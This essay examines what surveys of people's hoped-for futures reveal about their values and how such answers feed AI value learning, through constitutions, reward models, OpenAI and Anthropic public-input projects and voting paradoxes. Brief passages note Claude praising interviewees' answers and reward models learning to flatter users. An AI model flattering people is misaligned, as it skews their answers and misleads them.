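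How often people use AI matters much less for some questions. Among the about 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in private, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. No plausible change in the mix of users would therefore change that result much. Anthropic's summary doesn't break down the hopes by usage. If hopes varied with usage as much as worries about job loss did, usage could account for at most 16 points of the roughly 39-point gap between curing diseases and societal transformation.

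The respondents also differ in nationality, but in the published results, hopes vary by only a few percentage points by region. For example, learning was the main hope of 14% of people in Central Asia and 8% worldwide. Regional differences of that size couldn't explain most of the gap either.

This doesn't mean that using AI makes people less worried, since people who already worried less may have been readier to start. A second analysis of the interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), found what seems to be the opposite pattern. Among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those who described the biggest gains in speed were the most likely to see their own jobs as under threat. But that analysis concerned people's own jobs, while the Public Record asked about job loss as a harm from AI, and someone can easily worry about one and not the other.

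### Being interviewed by the product

The interviewees knew they were talking to an AI made by a company that wanted to improve it. Some may have been polite about AI for that reason. Others may have used the magic wand question to request product features, which would produce many wishes about e-mail and schedules and few about poverty. Anthropic accepts that people might have answered a human interviewer differently.

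Claude also praised people's answers, calling one "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated" in the published transcript. A trained human interviewer would try to avoid this, because people learn from praise which answers are welcome. According to Anthropic's privacy terms for the December sessions, Claude may also have known about the earlier chats of people who had switched on its memory feature. That could have improved its follow-up questions or steered people towards what they already used Claude for.

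Anthropic was surprised by how open people were. *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, suggests that people find it easier to be vulnerable when the listener isn't a person. One reader of the commentary was not convinced, having received very personal answers to large surveys inside other products that used simple open questions and no AI interviewer. The reader thought people open up because they care about the product and hear that their feedback will shape it. Anthropic had no comparison group that answered a plain form, so the study can't show whether the AI interviewer made people more open.

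### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic found that people who mentioned a benefit of AI were more likely to mention the matching harm. Emotional support is the clearest case. About 16% mentioned it as a benefit, and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. If the two were unrelated, about 2% (0.16 × 0.12) would mention both. Anthropic reports that 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% (16 + 12 − 22) mentioned both, which is three times the expected share.

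The interview may have encouraged this, because Claude asked people what they wanted and then what would be contrary to it. Anthropic acknowledges that this order could make people dwell on such tensions, and that active Claude users already think AI is worth using. But it argues that the order can't explain everything, because then all five pairs of benefits and harms should occur together about equally often. They occurred together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as expected. Anthropic adds that people who valued emotional support from AI were especially worried about becoming dependent on it, even though enthusiasts might be expected to defend AI.

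A uniform effect of question order can't be the whole explanation, but the effect may not be uniform. Someone who has just praised AI for emotional support and is then asked how AI could go wrong can easily think of getting too much of that support. It is a bigger step to go from praising AI for helping a small business to thinking of other people losing their jobs. Question order could therefore affect some pairs more than others. The economic pair did have the weakest link, as this explanation would predict.

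Talkative people are another possible cause, since they mention more of everything. Suppose half of the interviewees mention each topic at 1.5 times the average rate and the other half at 0.5 times. Any two topics will then occur together 1.25 times as often as expected, even if they are unrelated. Anthropic could check for this by pairing benefits with unrelated harms, such as emotional support with misinformation. A split sample would test the effect of order.

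The commentary also cites the study's appendix, where the average correlation between benefits and harms was 0.20 when people spoke from experience but only 0.07 when they spoke about what they expected. The writer concludes that people discover the harms of AI by using it. That may be right, but Anthropic interviewed each person once, so nobody can tell whether the worry came before or after the experience. People with more experience of AI may also have had more to say about it.

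### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers can separate these causes with a *crossed experiment*, which combines every version of each feature with every version of the others. They would recruit 8,000 American Claude users and 8,000 members of the general public, so that nationality doesn't get mixed up with usage. Within each group, they would randomly vary three things:

- **Subject:** "What do you hope AI will do for you?" or "What do you hope AI will do for society?"
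- **Form of answer:** an open question or a list of hopes.
- **Who asks:** Anthropic, with its name and Claude's shown, or a university, with the same questions in the same chat window.

This makes eight versions, each answered by 1,000 people from each group. Everyone gives three hopes in order of importance, so researchers can compare the results of counting only the first hope with those of counting all three, without needing separate groups. Coders should apply one set of categories to both the open answers and the items on the list, without knowing which version a person saw. In the open versions, they should code each answer before and after any follow-up questions.

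Here are some invented results, averaged over who asked. They give the share of people whose first hope was for society:

| | Open, "for you" | Open, "for society" | List, "for you" | List, "for society" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude users | 10% | 45% | 25% | 60% |
| General public | 15% | 50% | 30% | 65% |

The Claude interviews resemble the top left cell, at 10%, and the Public Record is closer to the bottom right, at 65%. The 55-point gap between those cells comes from the subject of the question (35 points), the list (15) and the population (5). Anyone who compared only those two cells might attribute the whole gap to the difference between Claude users and the public.

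Each comparison between two wordings within a population would have 4,000 people on each side, giving a margin of error of about two points. In real results, the effects probably wouldn't add up so neatly. A list might have a large effect on people thinking about their own lives and hardly any on people already thinking about society, and comparing the eight versions would show that too. Researchers could randomly assign every factor except whether someone uses Claude, so the experiment would measure how users differ from other people, not how using Claude affects their hopes.

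Anthropic treats the first Public Record as a baseline and plans to repeat it regularly, eventually outside the United States. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy terms allow it to compare the answers of people who take part more than once. If half the respondents to the next Public Record get the list of 17 hopes and the other half get the magic-wand question, the survey will test part of this design, and the first half's answers can still be compared with those from 2025.

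## What a stated vision shows about a person's values

Suppose a survey has avoided the problems of sampling, wording and coding. The hospital cleaner described quick access to doctors, a four-day week and neighbours who know each other, and the researcher understood her correctly. Saying that she *values* these things is a bigger claim. If she values them, they should make some difference to how she acts, and she should still want them once she knows more about them. Psychologists have mostly tested the first condition.

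### What visions predict

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies. The first found the correlations between utopianism, dissatisfaction and willingness to act described earlier. Correlations can't show which came first, so the second study was an experiment. People who had imagined and written about their own utopia reported a stronger wish to change their society, were less satisfied with it and were less inclined to defend it as fair. The task didn't make them more escapist.

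The third study tested *mental contrasting*, the idea that people pursue a goal harder if they picture it first and then consider the present. The paper's abstract reports evidence for this, but in a later review Fernando and colleagues say the support was incomplete. The study showed more clearly that people who thought about the present before their utopia became less motivated and more satisfied. How much a vision motivates someone therefore depends partly on the order of the two writing tasks, as well as on how much they care about the vision.

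The content of the utopia also matters. Fernando and colleagues randomly assigned 124 Americans to imagine a green utopia, imagine a science-fiction utopia, or describe an ordinary day. The three groups did not differ reliably in their motivation to change society, although the study was too small to detect a modest difference. Among people who imagined the green utopia, those who liked it more were more motivated (d = 0.89, a large effect on a scale measured in standard deviations). The link was much weaker for the science-fiction utopia (d = 0.26) and could be due to chance.

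In a second experiment, with 288 people, those who had imagined the green utopia said they were more likely to do things such as sign an environmental petition in the next 12 months than people in either of the other groups. They also thought ordinary people could do more to bring their utopia about.

That belief may explain why the science-fiction utopia motivated nobody. Someone who would love to live among helpful robots may think that engineers will build them with or without her. If so, her inaction is poor evidence that she doesn't care. The researchers also admit that they may have measured the wrong actions. For example, they didn't ask about donating to space exploration.

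In 2013, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues studied which features of an imagined future are associated with support for it. Participants imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or action on climate change, and rated how that society would differ from today's. According to Fernando and colleagues' review, people were more willing to support a change if they thought it would make society more caring and moral, and no other quality predicted support consistently. But people who already favour a change have a reason to predict that it will make everyone nicer, so their support may have caused the expectation.

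Later experiments suggest that the effect of utopian thinking on intentions is fragile. Badaan, Jost and colleagues, in *Imagining Better Societies*, had proposed that imagining a better society leads to action partly by giving people hope. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, tested this in two studies of Americans. Participants imagined a future in which the world had dealt with climate change or one in which it hadn't, and then rated their intentions to take climate action from 1 to 7:

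| Task | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagine a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Think about the present | not included | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.63 | 3.35 |

In the first study, imagining a good future raised intentions by 0.38 points, about a third of a standard deviation, compared with no task. The second study, which was preregistered, found no reliable overall effect. Imagining a good future made people more hopeful but less afraid. Hope and fear were both associated with stronger intentions, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

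Drop-out can also unbalance the groups in experiments like these. *The vision approach to social change*, by Bleh, Masson and colleagues, reports that in their first study, in Germany, 30% to 33% of people asked to imagine an ideal society dropped out, compared with 15% of those asked to describe a typical day. If the people who stay are keener on change, the vision group will seem more motivated even if the task had no effect. Bleh and colleagues found no sign of this in their data, and drop-out rates were closer between the groups after they added a warm-up task. In both of Daysh and colleagues' studies, the group with no task was the largest, which could be due to drop-out or chance.

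### Intentions and actions

Nearly all these results concern what people say they would do. Even "citizenship behaviour" was a measure of how much people wanted to take various actions, not whether they took them. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

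The exception is the first experiment by Fernando and colleagues, in which participants received a one-dollar bonus that they could keep or donate to any of four charities. Of the 82 people who had imagined a utopia, about 22 gave something to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. People who liked the utopia more were more likely to donate in the green group, but not in the science-fiction group.

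The study randomly assigned who read about the green utopia, but not who liked it, so it doesn't show that imagining one makes people generous. Environmentalists would probably have liked it and donated to the Sierra Club anyway. If so, people's ratings of the green utopia reflected something they already cared about enough to give money to, which makes the ratings useful to survey researchers. The evidence is limited to a couple of dozen donors who each gave at most a dollar.

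### People misjudge what will satisfy them

In their studies of *affective forecasting*, people's predictions of their own feelings, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In one study, young academics expected getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post, to affect their happiness for years. But academics who had already been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

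Gilbert and Wilson give two main reasons. People concentrate on the event and forget what else will be happening in their lives, and they underestimate how quickly they will come to terms with it. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found a similar mistake about places. Students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be happier. People who compare their society with a utopia may well make the same mistake, thinking about the differences and overlooking what would stay the same.

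Other psychologists, including Linda Levine and Heather Lench, argue that the method exaggerates the error. People may predict how they will feel *about* an event, while researchers later measure how they feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson dispute this, and the size of the error remains uncertain.

Even a large error would undermine only some wishes. If the cleaner wants a four-day week because she expects to feel rested, but she would spend the fifth day worrying about money, she has misjudged what she wants. If she wants everyone to see a doctor quickly because she thinks it unfair that some people wait, learning that average happiness would hardly rise gives her little reason to drop that wish. Researchers therefore need to know why a person wants something before they can decide whether misprediction counts against the wish.

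### Wishes adapt to what seems attainable

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously lowering their wishes to fit what they can get. He distinguished this from choosing to want less, as someone might after thinking hard about what matters to her.

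The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want little, so a researcher who relies on their stated wishes will underestimate what they lack. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in rural India who had no reliable clean water. They didn't regard themselves as malnourished until a government programme gave them something to compare their lives with, and they then began to demand improvements.

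This makes it hard to interpret what the cleaner left out. She asked to see a doctor within the week, but someone used to better care might have asked to see one the same day. She said nothing about studying or travelling, perhaps because she gave up on both long ago. Asking her for an ideal rather than a realistic improvement may help a little, but she can't report a wish she no longer has.

People who describe a modest utopia may know exactly what they are missing. The philosopher Uma Narayan argues that many women in restrictive communities accept some rules in return for things they need, and that outsiders wrongly assume these women have been fooled. Wanting less can also be sensible. If a man of 60 no longer hopes to play professional football, researchers have no reason to correct his answer by adding that hope back.

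Adaptation mainly removes wishes that seem hopeless, so it can't easily explain a wish that someone keeps despite thinking it hopeless. The cleaner said her whole vision wouldn't happen, but she described it anyway. Her answer is therefore better evidence of what she cares about than the same answer from someone who expects it to come true.

### Who is in power

A vision may also depend on recent events. For *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando and colleagues combined seven datasets collected between 2015 and 2023 from 1,413 Americans and Australians. Participants placed themselves on a political scale and filled in the Utopianism Scale, which includes statements such as "I often think about what an ideal society might look like".

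The surveys only partly supported the stereotype that utopians are left-wing. In the United States, around the time of the 2016 election, people at both political extremes thought more about ideal societies than people in the centre, by roughly half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. In Australia, such thinking was more common on the left, but the later samples also showed a slight rise on the right. The researchers suggest this may be because Australia elected a Labor government in 2022, after nearly a decade of conservative rule, giving people on the right more reason to imagine something different.

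The American correlations seem to fit this explanation, but the main analysis found no reliable change over time in the United States. Before the 2016 election, conservatives were slightly less inclined than liberals to think about ideal societies (correlations of −0.20 and −0.14). The correlation was +0.11 in both later samples, but chance could explain both of these results. The samples also differed in other ways. For example, 20% of participants in 2021 called themselves very conservative, compared with about 4% in the earlier samples.

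The study measures how much people think about an ideal society rather than which society they want, and a person might want the same one whoever governs. Each sample contained different people, so the results can't show that any individual changed. Political orientation, time, age and gender together explained only 5% of the variation among Americans and 9% among Australians. At most, the results suggest that circumstances may affect who has a vision ready when a researcher asks. A survey just after an election might collect more detailed visions from the losing side, even if nobody's values had changed.

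### Futures that nobody can picture

Visions may also fall short because the best futures are beyond what people can imagine. One philosopher distinguishes *concrete utopias*, described in specific and familiar terms, from *sublime utopias*, which stress how far the best future lies beyond present understanding. The philosopher's example of a concrete utopia comes from a friend who hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Almost everything that survey respondents write is concrete.

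He worries that such visions are too small, not that they are odd or that many people would dislike them. He borrows an illustration from Nick Bostrom, in which great apes consider whether to evolve into humans and list the unlimited supply of bananas as an advantage. They would be right about the bananas but would miss nearly everything else about human life. If people's descendants could greatly improve their own minds, a present-day vision of shorter working hours and clean cities might miss just as much.

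Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but have little content. "Eternal union with God" is less likely to be wrong in its details than a heaven where angels sing and families are reunited, but it is harder to want. A survey coder could not use an answer such as "something better than I can imagine".

The philosopher tries to give sublime utopias some content by starting from the best moments of people's lives. He argues that these moments show life can be much better than it usually is, and that minds could go much further in the same direction because human brains are nowhere near the limits of what is physically possible. He thinks people who experienced such a future would recognise it as theirs. A survey can't test whether they would, though researchers could ask respondents to describe their best moments and what made them good.

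The philosopher accepts that he could be wrong about what people value. Better minds may be possible, but people might not want lives so unlike their own. In that case, the familiar details in their visions would be what they cared about. His objection matters much less for a survey about society in thirty years than for one about the distant future. He thinks people today should leave it to a wiser civilisation to work out the details of the best future.

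### Would reflection repair the answers?

All four doubts suggest that people might give better answers if they knew more and had longer to think. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this idea into a proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. He meant it as a starting aim for an AI powerful enough to shape the future.

Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing a decision from a *volition*, his word for what a person would want with a better understanding. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is box B. Working out his volition takes only one extra fact, and Fred would agree at once if someone told him.

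The proposal extends this to humanity. An AI would predict people's *extrapolated* wishes, meaning what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where these wishes were *coherent*, that is, where they mostly agreed.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious:

- *Spread*: the AI can't predict what a person would want, because the extrapolation could go many ways.
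- *Muddle*: the person's wishes conflict with each other, even after extrapolation.
- *Distance*: the predicted wish is so far from the person's present views that it would be hard to explain to her.

He also wants predicted wishes to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about, so a warning that people would regret something should need less agreement than an instruction to do something they can't yet understand. He intended the procedure as a first step, which people's predicted wishes could replace.

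For the cleaner, knowing more could correct a mistaken belief about what a four-day week would do to her pay, and thinking faster might help her picture futures she can't describe now. But adaptation is harder to correct. If she has learned to think that ambition isn't for people like her, "the person she wished she were" may also have no ambitions, and a procedure that starts from her present ideals could then preserve the adaptation.

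The result could also depend on the order of the improvements. If the cleaner reads a lot of economics and then spends a year talking with her neighbours, she may reach a different view than she would in the opposite order. Someone has to choose between such procedures, and that choice already involves values. A survey can't observe an extrapolated wish. At most, researchers can ask people about reflection, or give them some information and time and record what changes.

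### What people say about changing their minds

One group of researchers asked about reflection directly in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, recruited through Positly from Mechanical Turk. The survey covered eight moral questions, including abortion, eating meat and closed borders. As expected, respondents disagreed. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

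The researchers then asked whether people would change their view if a relevant fact were different. Most of those who didn't think early abortion was immoral said they would keep their view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Some people said they would change their minds about eating meat if animals had humanlike consciousness. More than 80% thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change a moral belief in the next ten years.

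This doesn't necessarily mean that people are closed-minded. Someone who supports abortion because they believe a woman has a right to decide about her own body can consistently keep that view whether or not the fetus is conscious. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by first asking people to say in their own words what mattered to them, but no single fact is relevant to everyone's reasons. People may also be wrong when they predict whether they would change their minds, just as they can be when they predict their feelings.

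The researchers also asked what makes a good social policy, and respondents rated seven answers:

- A representative body, such as an elected government, creates it.
- A team of world-class experts creates it.
- Well-intentioned experts who disagree debate it.
- It comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time.
- Most people consent to it.
- It maximises happiness.
- The respondent's friends and family agree with it.

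On average, people agreed with all seven, and democracy was the favourite. They agreed more when they imagined a future society of well-meaning people who were much cleverer and better educated than anyone today. They agreed less when the answer led to the opposite of their own moral view, and less still when that view was about abortion. Even then, they agreed on average with everything except friends and family.

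The researchers call this mild evidence that people would accept the result of a good process even if they disliked it. There are reasons to discount it further. People tend to agree with survey statements, and no respondent had to live with a policy they opposed. Most respondents also expected each process to move towards their own view, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so that expectation can't explain all of the approval. Also, two of the seven answers, maximising happiness and having most people's consent, describe what a policy should achieve and don't involve reflection.

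People can also accept a result without coming to believe it is right. A voter who loses a referendum on abortion may obey the new law and still think it is wrong. The survey suggests that people may accept certain ways of settling disagreements, which is relevant to whether a collective choice is legitimate, but it doesn't show which moral views they would hold after reflection.

### What an answer still supports

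Three kinds of inference remain reasonable. The first is about *salience*, or what is on a person's mind. If the cleaner mentions doctors without a prompt, access to health care matters to her now, even if she would answer differently after ten years of thought. Circumstances can change what is salient, so researchers should report when they asked and what was in the news.

Researchers can also learn from the specific futures people reject. Someone who reads about a society and says she wouldn't live there is reacting to something definite, and she doesn't have to imagine anything better. Her refusal is good evidence that she objects to the society as she understood it, but weaker evidence that she would be unhappy there, because people overestimate how much changes will affect them and often prefer what they already have. Even so, a mistaken refusal may only delay a change that people can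 still make later, while a mistaken plan for everyone may be hard to undo. Yudkowsky prefers warnings to instructions for similar reasons.

People's reasons are also useful because researchers can test them. If the cleaner says she wants the four-day week for rest, they can ask whether she would still want it if her work were less tiring. If she would, she has other reasons, which they can then ask about. This step matters because many people who were asked about abortion kept their view when a fact that seemed relevant changed.

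## Using the results as inputs to value learning

The hospital cleaner's vision is a paragraph about doctors, working hours and neighbours. To use visions like this for value learning, an AI developer has to turn thousands of such paragraphs into aims that a system can act on. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides this job into three decisions: whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them into one collective result (*aggregation*).

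Baum argues that developers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because someone would first have to give it a rule for making them. He compares this with women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere got the vote only after men had voted to grant it.

### Whose views, and which of their views

Baum's main example is a self-driving car. If the car learns how fast to drive only from its passengers, the people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. A survey's sample similarly determines who has standing, often without anyone noticing. A poll of adults, for example, excludes the quarter or so of humanity that is under 15.

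A developer can give standing to people who can't be surveyed, such as those born in 2150, and appoint someone to answer on their behalf. The developer can also give standing too broadly. If AI systems have standing and every copy gets a vote, whoever makes the most copies controls the result.

How a study measures values can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains than present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6%, meaning people valued future gains slightly more, to infinity, meaning future gains were worth nothing to them. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates. An AI might save for the distant future or use everything up now, depending on which study it learned from.

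People also act against their stated views. The cleaner may describe a utopia with a four-day week and then accept every extra shift because she needs the money. An AI that learned only from her shifts, and not from her survey answer, might conclude that she enjoys working long hours.

A developer could instead try to work out what people would want after reflection, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Baum doubts that reflection always improves a view. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks this conclusion is worse than whatever Benatar believed before. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on their own moral views.

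### Four routes into an AI system

A system can use survey answers as written principles, preference data, evidence about people's values or a list of futures to avoid. Each of these forms loses some of what people expressed.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* trains AI models using a list of written principles called a constitution. A model picks which of two draft replies better fits a principle, and many such choices become training data. The cleaner's wish about neighbours might become "Choose the response that most helps people get to know those who live near them." That principle leaves out how many people wanted this, how strongly, on what conditions and what they would give up for it. General wishes also make weak instructions. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier researchers found that a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, but specific ones were better for steering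 the details of its behaviour.

For preference data, people see two replies from an AI and choose the better one. In a survey of visions, they could compare two societies. Developers use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each option a score, and then train the AI to produce whatever scores highly. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

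If 60% of people choose A over B, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This gap is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 40% of people find A intolerable. An AI trained only to get the highest score would always give everyone A.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such choices also don't reveal why someone preferred A, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public. She can't ask for something that neither option contains. In the free answers they studied, people often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do only on request, and a choice between two replies can't express that. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that reward models can also learn things nobody intended, including quirks in how people labelled the data and a tendency to flatter users.

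A system that treats answers as evidence keeps more of the information. It assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about what a person values, updates them using her answers, and can ask more questions while it is unsure. But the designer has to assume something about how values lead to answers. Suppose the system starts out 50% confident that the cleaner would like to study, she doesn't mention studying, and the designer assumes that people who don't want to study never mention it. How far the system's confidence should fall then depends on how likely the designer thinks she would be to mention studying if she wanted to.

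- If the designer thinks that 90% of people who want to study would say so, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.
- If the designer thinks that only 20% would say so, because the rest have given up on it, the probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

The cleaner's silence is consistent with both assumptions. Adaptive preferences make the second more plausible for someone in her position, but her answer can't confirm it.

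Finally, a developer can record only the futures that people reject, since rejections are among the firmer answers in a survey. But a list of rejected futures doesn't help anyone choose among the rest, and it can grow until few are left. If 20 groups each independently vetoed a tenth of all possible futures, only 0.9^20, or about 12%, would be left. Researchers are still working on how to combine people's limits. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) through a project on aggregating safety preferences for AI.

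### What developers have tried

The best-known projects asked people how an AI assistant should behave, a much narrower subject than an ideal society. They used written principles and rankings, and none built a model of each person's values.

In 2023, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained what they believed was the first language model to use principles collected from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements through a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal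 activity, which left 275 statements.

A computer then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, a measure called *group-aware consensus*. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it.

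*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. It is stricter than a simple majority, since a successful statement needs at least 72% support in each group, but it gives little protection to a minority spread across the groups. If 10% of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

The researchers reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's principles and the other on those Anthropic had published for its Claude models. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions were the same, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

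The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% and 85.2% on school maths. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but its answers matched Americans' political opinions two to three percentage points less well, for conservatives and liberals alike. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public's principles for an assistant are therefore not a summary of what Americans want for their society.

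None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, though Huang and colleagues give examples. In one, they asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained the scientific consensus, and the other model refused to answer. They also left it to the model to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect something closer to people's considered values. About 500 Americans discussed three divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion, with a chatbot that asked what an AI should pay attention to when answering. The chatbot summarised each person's answer as a value. Participants then read about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another and voted on whether those people had become wiser. The result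 is a *moral graph*, in which arrows lead from one value to another that participants considered wiser in a given situation.

Nearly nine in ten participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers hadn't trained a model on the graph, so this figure measures satisfaction with the process, not any change in an AI. The votes about wisdom give more evidence of reflective endorsement than simple approval would, although participants were judging someone else's change of mind rather than changing their own.

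OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a study of the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

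OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training rather than the document. The company could check by having the model rank the replies without the Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. The main result was a change of wording. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the revised text clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, candidate or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed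 erotica until it had better safeguards. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and didn't report testing a model's behaviour before and after the changes.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same study to examine why people preferred certain replies. Participants had rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The researchers published these as one dataset and made a shorter one with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

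In the full dataset, each criterion that a reply meets adds its average rating, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, to the reply's score. An average rating of 5 from 16 people therefore counts the same as a 10 from one person, since 5 × 2 = 10 × 1. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim this is the best formula, and another would produce different winners from the same answers.

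The researchers tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. A crowd's average preference is easier to predict than the preferences of its members, and an AI that satisfied the average would still often disappoint individuals.

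The shorter dataset also leaves out disagreement. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked, while others wanted relevant Islamic context. The shorter dataset includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this dataset often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They used the criteria to score existing GPT-5 models and didn't report training a new one.

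Companies still write the main documents themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says this constitution doesn't come from the governed. The blogger thezvi observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it also doesn't specify who must approve changes. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, said he wouldn't claim that Claude always follows it. A public vision could therefore be included in such a document and still not affect what the system does.

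### When every majority gets its way

The projects above left most conflicts between principles unresolved. A survey of visions can't leave conflicts unresolved so easily, because some popular properties of utopia may be impossible to combine.

Suppose a survey asks about three properties. *Plenty* means that everyone can consume a great deal, *growth* means a rising population, and *wilderness* means leaving half of the land wild. Assume that any two are possible together but not all three. Plenty and growth would use up the land, growth and wilderness would require people to live modestly, and plenty and wilderness would require a stable population. Three groups of equal size each want a different pair.

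Two-thirds of respondents want plenty, two-thirds want growth and two-thirds want wilderness, but no society can have all three. Each respondent asked for only two of these properties, so their individual wishes are consistent. A developer who counts support for each property separately, then adds every one with a majority to a constitution, would be telling the AI to build an impossible society.

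Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish *moral aggregation*, which covers weighing several values against each other, from *social aggregation*, which combines the views of several people. The developer in the example combined the people first and left the values to fight it out afterwards. Letting each person weigh the values first, and then voting on whole societies, avoids the impossible result. It may not produce a winner, though. Suppose the groups rank the three possible societies like this:

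| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Plenty and growth | Growth and wilderness | Plenty and wilderness |
| Group B | Growth and wilderness | Plenty and wilderness | Plenty and growth |
| Group C | Plenty and wilderness | Plenty and growth | Growth and wilderness |

Two-thirds of respondents prefer a society with plenty and growth to one with growth and wilderness. Two-thirds also prefer growth and wilderness to plenty and wilderness, and two-thirds prefer plenty and wilderness to plenty and growth. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the developer holds a vote between two of the societies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

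The rules used in the public-input projects wouldn't help much. If the three groups were the opinion groups in Huang and colleagues' method, plenty would score 1 × 0 × 1, or zero, because group B doesn't want it, and growth and wilderness would also score zero. The constitution would leave out all three, and the AI would have to decide by itself. The method behind the short version of CoVal keeps the highest-rated compatible items, so it would select two of the three properties. If all three had the same average rating, the choice would be arbitrary.

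A developer could also ask how strongly people feel. If groups A and B hardly care which society they get and group C cares intensely, C's first choice looks best. But using these answers requires comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, and people who know how the system works have a reason to exaggerate. Some people also hold values that they would not trade for anything. Baum notes that if one person would never accept the loss of wild land and another would never accept a limit on families, their preferences seem to be infinitely strong and opposed.

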